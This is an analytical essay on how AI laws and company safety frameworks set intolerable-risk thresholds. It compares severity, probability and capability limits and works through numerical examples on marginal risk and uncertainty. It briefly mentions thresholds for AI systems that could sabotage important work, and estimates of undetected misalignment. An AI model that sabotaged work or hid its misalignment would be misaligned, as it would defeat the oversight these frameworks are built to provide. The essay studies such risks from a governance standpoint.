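*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, by Deepika Raman and colleagues at UC Berkeley, counts severe harm to public safety and human rights as intolerable, along with inequality, economic loss and unwelcome changes to a society's values. An earlier draft covered only dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. The team widened the scope after workshop participants pointed to slower harms, such as discrimination by systems that many institutions use.

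Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare disasters may produce a broad range instead of a clear line. They conclude that developers should leave a margin of safety and adopt "good, not perfect" thresholds instead of waiting for better data. This is reasonable for biological weapons, where the harm can be measured in a known unit and only its probability is uncertain. It helps less with unwelcome changes to values, because people first have to agree on which changes are unwelcome.

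### What laws and companies use now

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced. The thresholds could be based on capability, estimated risk or other measures. The table compares the main laws and company frameworks as of December 2026.

| Rule | Severity | Probability | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | No number, only a "foreseeable and material" risk | Developers choose their own thresholds |
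| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Same figures as SB 53 | No number | Developers choose their own thresholds |
| EU Code of Practice | No number | Optional in the tiers | Required, and measurable |
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | None | "High" and "Critical" levels |
| Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* | In words, such as "catastrophic" | In words, such as "significantly more likely" | Four thresholds |
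| Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* | "Severe scale", without a definition | None | "Critical capability levels" |

Both laws specify a severity of harm, OpenAI specifies both severity and capabilities, and the other three rely mainly on capabilities. None of the six sets a numerical limit on probability. The UK's Health and Safety Executive and the California legislature both chose about 50 people as the size of a major accident, but only the British limit includes a frequency, 1 in 5,000 a year. Under SB 53, therefore, one company could treat a 1-in-1,000 chance as material and another could disagree.

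California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Anterola and colleagues point out that the law penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks but not for failing to meet a common standard. Fines can reach $1 million per violation. New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, which banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act dropped that ban and follows California's approach. It takes effect in January 2027.

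The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define tiers for each systemic risk, including at least one that their model has not yet reached. They must also leave a safety margin and estimate the probability and severity of each risk, though the estimates may be in words. They must not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable, but each company proposes its own definition of acceptable risk.

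Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research. For each, a developer should make a strong argument that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Version 3.4 took effect in July, and Anthropic still listed it as current in December. The policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, and Anthropic addresses SB 53's definition in a separate document.

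Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also describes likelihoods in words. For example, it calls severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice "very unlikely", but gives no number that readers could compare with a limit.

Some thresholds for automated AI research are numerical, but they measure the speed of progress rather than harm. Anthropic's applies if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause, or if models could replace its entire research staff at a competitive cost. One of OpenAI's criteria is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

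Companies can also change thresholds that are defined in words. In April 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons applied to models that could "significantly help" attackers such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The company acknowledged that, taken literally, this described many existing models. In May it changed the wording to models that can replace scarce experts. The company says the old wording never described the danger it had in mind, which may be true. Because neither version includes a level of acceptable risk, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the change corrected the threshold or weakened it.

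### How twelve frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of twelve companies in December 2025. They drew up 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and scored each framework from 0 to 100 per cent on every criterion. Two researchers scored the frameworks first, and two others checked the scores. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider".

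Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 33. Cohere scored lowest, at 8 per cent, and the median was 18. An imaginary company that copied the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54.

Companies scored especially low on defining how much risk they would accept. Meta scored highest, at 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI at 16 and xAI at 13. Almost all the others scored below 10. Most companies described some unacceptable outcome, and xAI gave numbers (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage), but none combined severity with probability. No company scored above 10 per cent for setting measurable targets for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attempts that get past them.

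Stelling and colleagues scored companies' written frameworks rather than their conduct, so a careless company with a detailed framework would outscore a careful one with a vague framework. They also checked whether each framework set a threshold, but not whether the threshold was in the right place. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped to write the framework of the Emirati company G42, which came third. The version of Anthropic's framework they scored is now out of date. But their finding about probability does not depend on fine judgements, since anyone can check whether a framework states a probability, and Anthropic's current policy still gives no number for it.

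### April 2026: two models and two sets of rules

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. As an earlier section described, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six out of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that Mythos Preview could solve 73 per cent of expert-level hacking exercises.

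OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as "High" for cyber risk. A model reaches that level if it can automate either attacks on reasonably well-protected targets or the discovery and use of important software flaws. The classification led OpenAI to apply safeguards, run a programme that gives vetted users wider access, and report the test results publicly.

According to Anterola and colleagues, Mythos Preview would also have been "High" under OpenAI's definition. But version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which had taken effect five days before the announcement, had no cyber threshold. Until February, Anthropic had mentioned destructive cyberattacks in the policy as a possible serious risk and said that the exact threshold was not yet clear. It then dropped the category without setting a threshold.

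The model without a threshold nevertheless had the more restricted release. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software, while OpenAI made GPT-5.5 widely available with safeguards. A company can be cautious without a rule that requires it, but a rule makes its decisions more predictable. Outsiders could work out in advance what OpenAI had to do with a model like GPT-5.5, but they had to wait for Anthropic's decision, and Anthropic's policy would not have prevented a different one.

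Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum that would have covered both models. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the simulated attack even once, under fixed conditions and with a fixed amount of computing. The amount matters because models get further when they can use more computing on an attempt.

To avoid being triggered by one lucky run, the rule applies only if the lower end of the confidence interval for the model's success rate is above zero. This precaution does nothing, because a single success in any number of attempts puts the lower end above zero. More attempts therefore make the rule much more likely to apply. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of triggering it in ten attempts and a 99 per cent chance in a hundred. A rule that required a lower end above, say, 5 per cent would be harder to trigger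 by luck.

### Who sets the limit

At the moment, developers mostly set their own limits. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and how to respond, and then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Stelling and colleagues scored nearly every company zero on seeking outside guidance about how much risk to accept.

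Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits on acceptable risk, because the public bears that risk. Regulators also have intelligence about would-be attackers that companies lack. But they know less about the models than companies do, and they may have to make their own risk estimates to check a company's, which requires staff who understand both AI and the harm in question.

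In June 2026, Anthropic called for governments to have the authority to block risky models, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its chief executive returned to the subject in November with a set of principles for AI legislation (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Governments would still need a standard for when to block a model. Without one, they would make the same unstated judgements about acceptable risk that companies make now.

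Because the limit depends on values, legislators could set it after consulting the people at risk. Developers would estimate the risk of their models, and independent assessors would check the estimates.

### One model or the whole industry

A limit that looks strict for one model may be lax for the industry. Suppose a regulator allows each model a 1-in-10,000 annual chance of causing a disaster. With 50 such models in use, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.5 per cent a year, or 5 per cent over a decade.

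The regulator could instead set a limit for the whole industry and divide it among models, as the aviation agency divided its limit among 100 failures. This is harder for AI because anyone can release a new model at any time, whereas the number of parts in an airliner is fairly stable. Equal shares would also give a model with a thousand users the same limit as one with a billion. Shares based on use would be fairer, but a rarely used model can still help an attacker.

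Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risk at an acceptable level regardless of what others do. It made that promise in the first version of its policy, and committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time (GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Since February 2026, the policy has separated what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic attributes the change to competition, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

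This could be true, but any developer can say the same, and if they all do, none will pause. Anthropic partly addresses this with conditional promises. For instance, if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development as needed until there is a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. But it admits that it will often know too little about its competitors to tell whether the condition applies. A legal limit on all developers would solve the problem within one country, but not between countries.

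### Total risk or added risk

For harms that already exist, such as cybercrime, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer a limit on the added risk, also called marginal risk. They want this limit stated as an absolute number, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Choosing a baseline for comparison is difficult. Ziosi and colleagues found that developers use many, including human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models. Under a similar principle in European transport regulation, a new system should be at least as safe as existing ones, so trains that follow this rule cannot become less safe. But if an AI developer may add a little risk to whatever already exists, the total risk can keep growing.

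Suppose the limit is again 30 added deaths a year, and each new model adds 25:

| | Deaths per year | Added since the previous model | Added since before AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | | |
| Model 1 | 45 | 25 | 25 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 25 | 50 |
| Model 3 | 95 | 25 | 75 |
| Model 4 | 120 | 25 | 100 |

All four models pass if the developer compares each with the previous one, but only the first passes if the baseline stays fixed. Ziosi and colleagues mention the analogy of a frog in slowly heating water.

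Several company thresholds do have fixed baselines. OpenAI compares help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, Anthropic compares help with new weapons to the best AI models of 2023, and Google DeepMind compares cyberattacks to those expected in a world without generative AI. But OpenAI's framework lets the company consider competitors' practices when judging whether its safeguards are adequate, as did an older version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's current version requires the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

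Comparing a model's risk with that of its competitors is sometimes justified. If anyone can already download an equally capable model, withholding another may save nobody, yet a limit on total risk would still block its release. The increase in risk since a fixed date is more useful for deciding whether the industry as a whole needs stricter rules.

Comparisons with models that do not exist yet are harder to defend. A developer that expects a rival to release a dangerous model next month can describe its own release as harmless, and the rival can reason the same way. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

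### Whether benefits can offset harm

Regulators often allow more risk when an activity is more useful, and maritime regulators tried to calculate how much more. They took aviation, an industry with a good safety record, estimated its benefit to society from company revenues, and divided that by the number of deaths. They then applied the ratio to shipping. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, because revenue leaves out much of the value of benefits such as scientific discoveries. Using revenue would also mean counting a chatbot's income from compulsive users as a benefit.

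Anthropic now explains in each risk report whether it believes the benefits justify the risks. It sets no ratio of benefits to risks. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for decisions where safety is critical and many effects are uncertain or impossible to price.

Whether to release a model without a safeguard should be decided by comparing the outcomes with and without it. A common mistake is to weigh all the model's benefits against the harm from leaving the safeguard out. Suppose a model without a filter would save 100 lives a year through better medical advice and add 18.4 deaths from attacks, a net saving of 81.6 lives. Suppose also that a filter would cut the deaths from attacks to 4 but, by blocking some legitimate questions, reduce the lives saved to 95. The net saving would then be 91 lives, so the benefits justify releasing the model with the filter but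 not without it.

One compromise, based on the two-limit system, would be to count benefits below the upper limit when deciding which safeguards are worthwhile, but to let no benefit justify exceeding that limit. This would protect people who face the risk and gain little from the model. However, the upper limit will sometimes block a model that would have prevented more deaths than it caused, so it should be high enough for this to be rare.

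### When the range straddles the limit

In the worked example, 18.4 was only the middle of a range from 2.3 to 147 added deaths a year. With a limit of 30, the developer can get whichever answer it likes by choosing the figure to compare:

| Figure | Added deaths per year | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 18.4 | Passes |
| Mean | 41 | Fails |
| Upper end of the 90% range | 147 | Fails |

There is about a 35 per cent chance that the true figure is above the limit. The developer therefore has to decide, before it makes the estimate, whether to compare the limit with the mean, the median or the upper end of the range. A limit on expected deaths calls for the mean. Using the upper end is the most cautious choice, but it will hold back more models that would have turned out to be safe enough.

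If the result is still in doubt, the developer can look for better evidence on the input that matters most, here the success rate or the deaths per success. It can also release the model to fewer people. If approved customers account for a fifth of the exposure that public access would bring, the upper end of the range falls from 147 to 29, just under the limit. The developer would have to show that its vetting reduces exposure that much. For the cybercrime estimate of $67.9 billion a year, Anterola and colleagues calculate that vetting and other safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public access to bring the added harm down to $1 billion.

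The choice of rule can also depend on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. If people use the model through the developer's own servers, the developer can withdraw it when the estimate proves too low, so comparing the mean with the limit may be enough. A developer cannot recall published weights, so before publishing them it should require the upper end of the range to be below the limit. With the invented exposure factor of 3 from the earlier example, that upper end would be 441 deaths a year.
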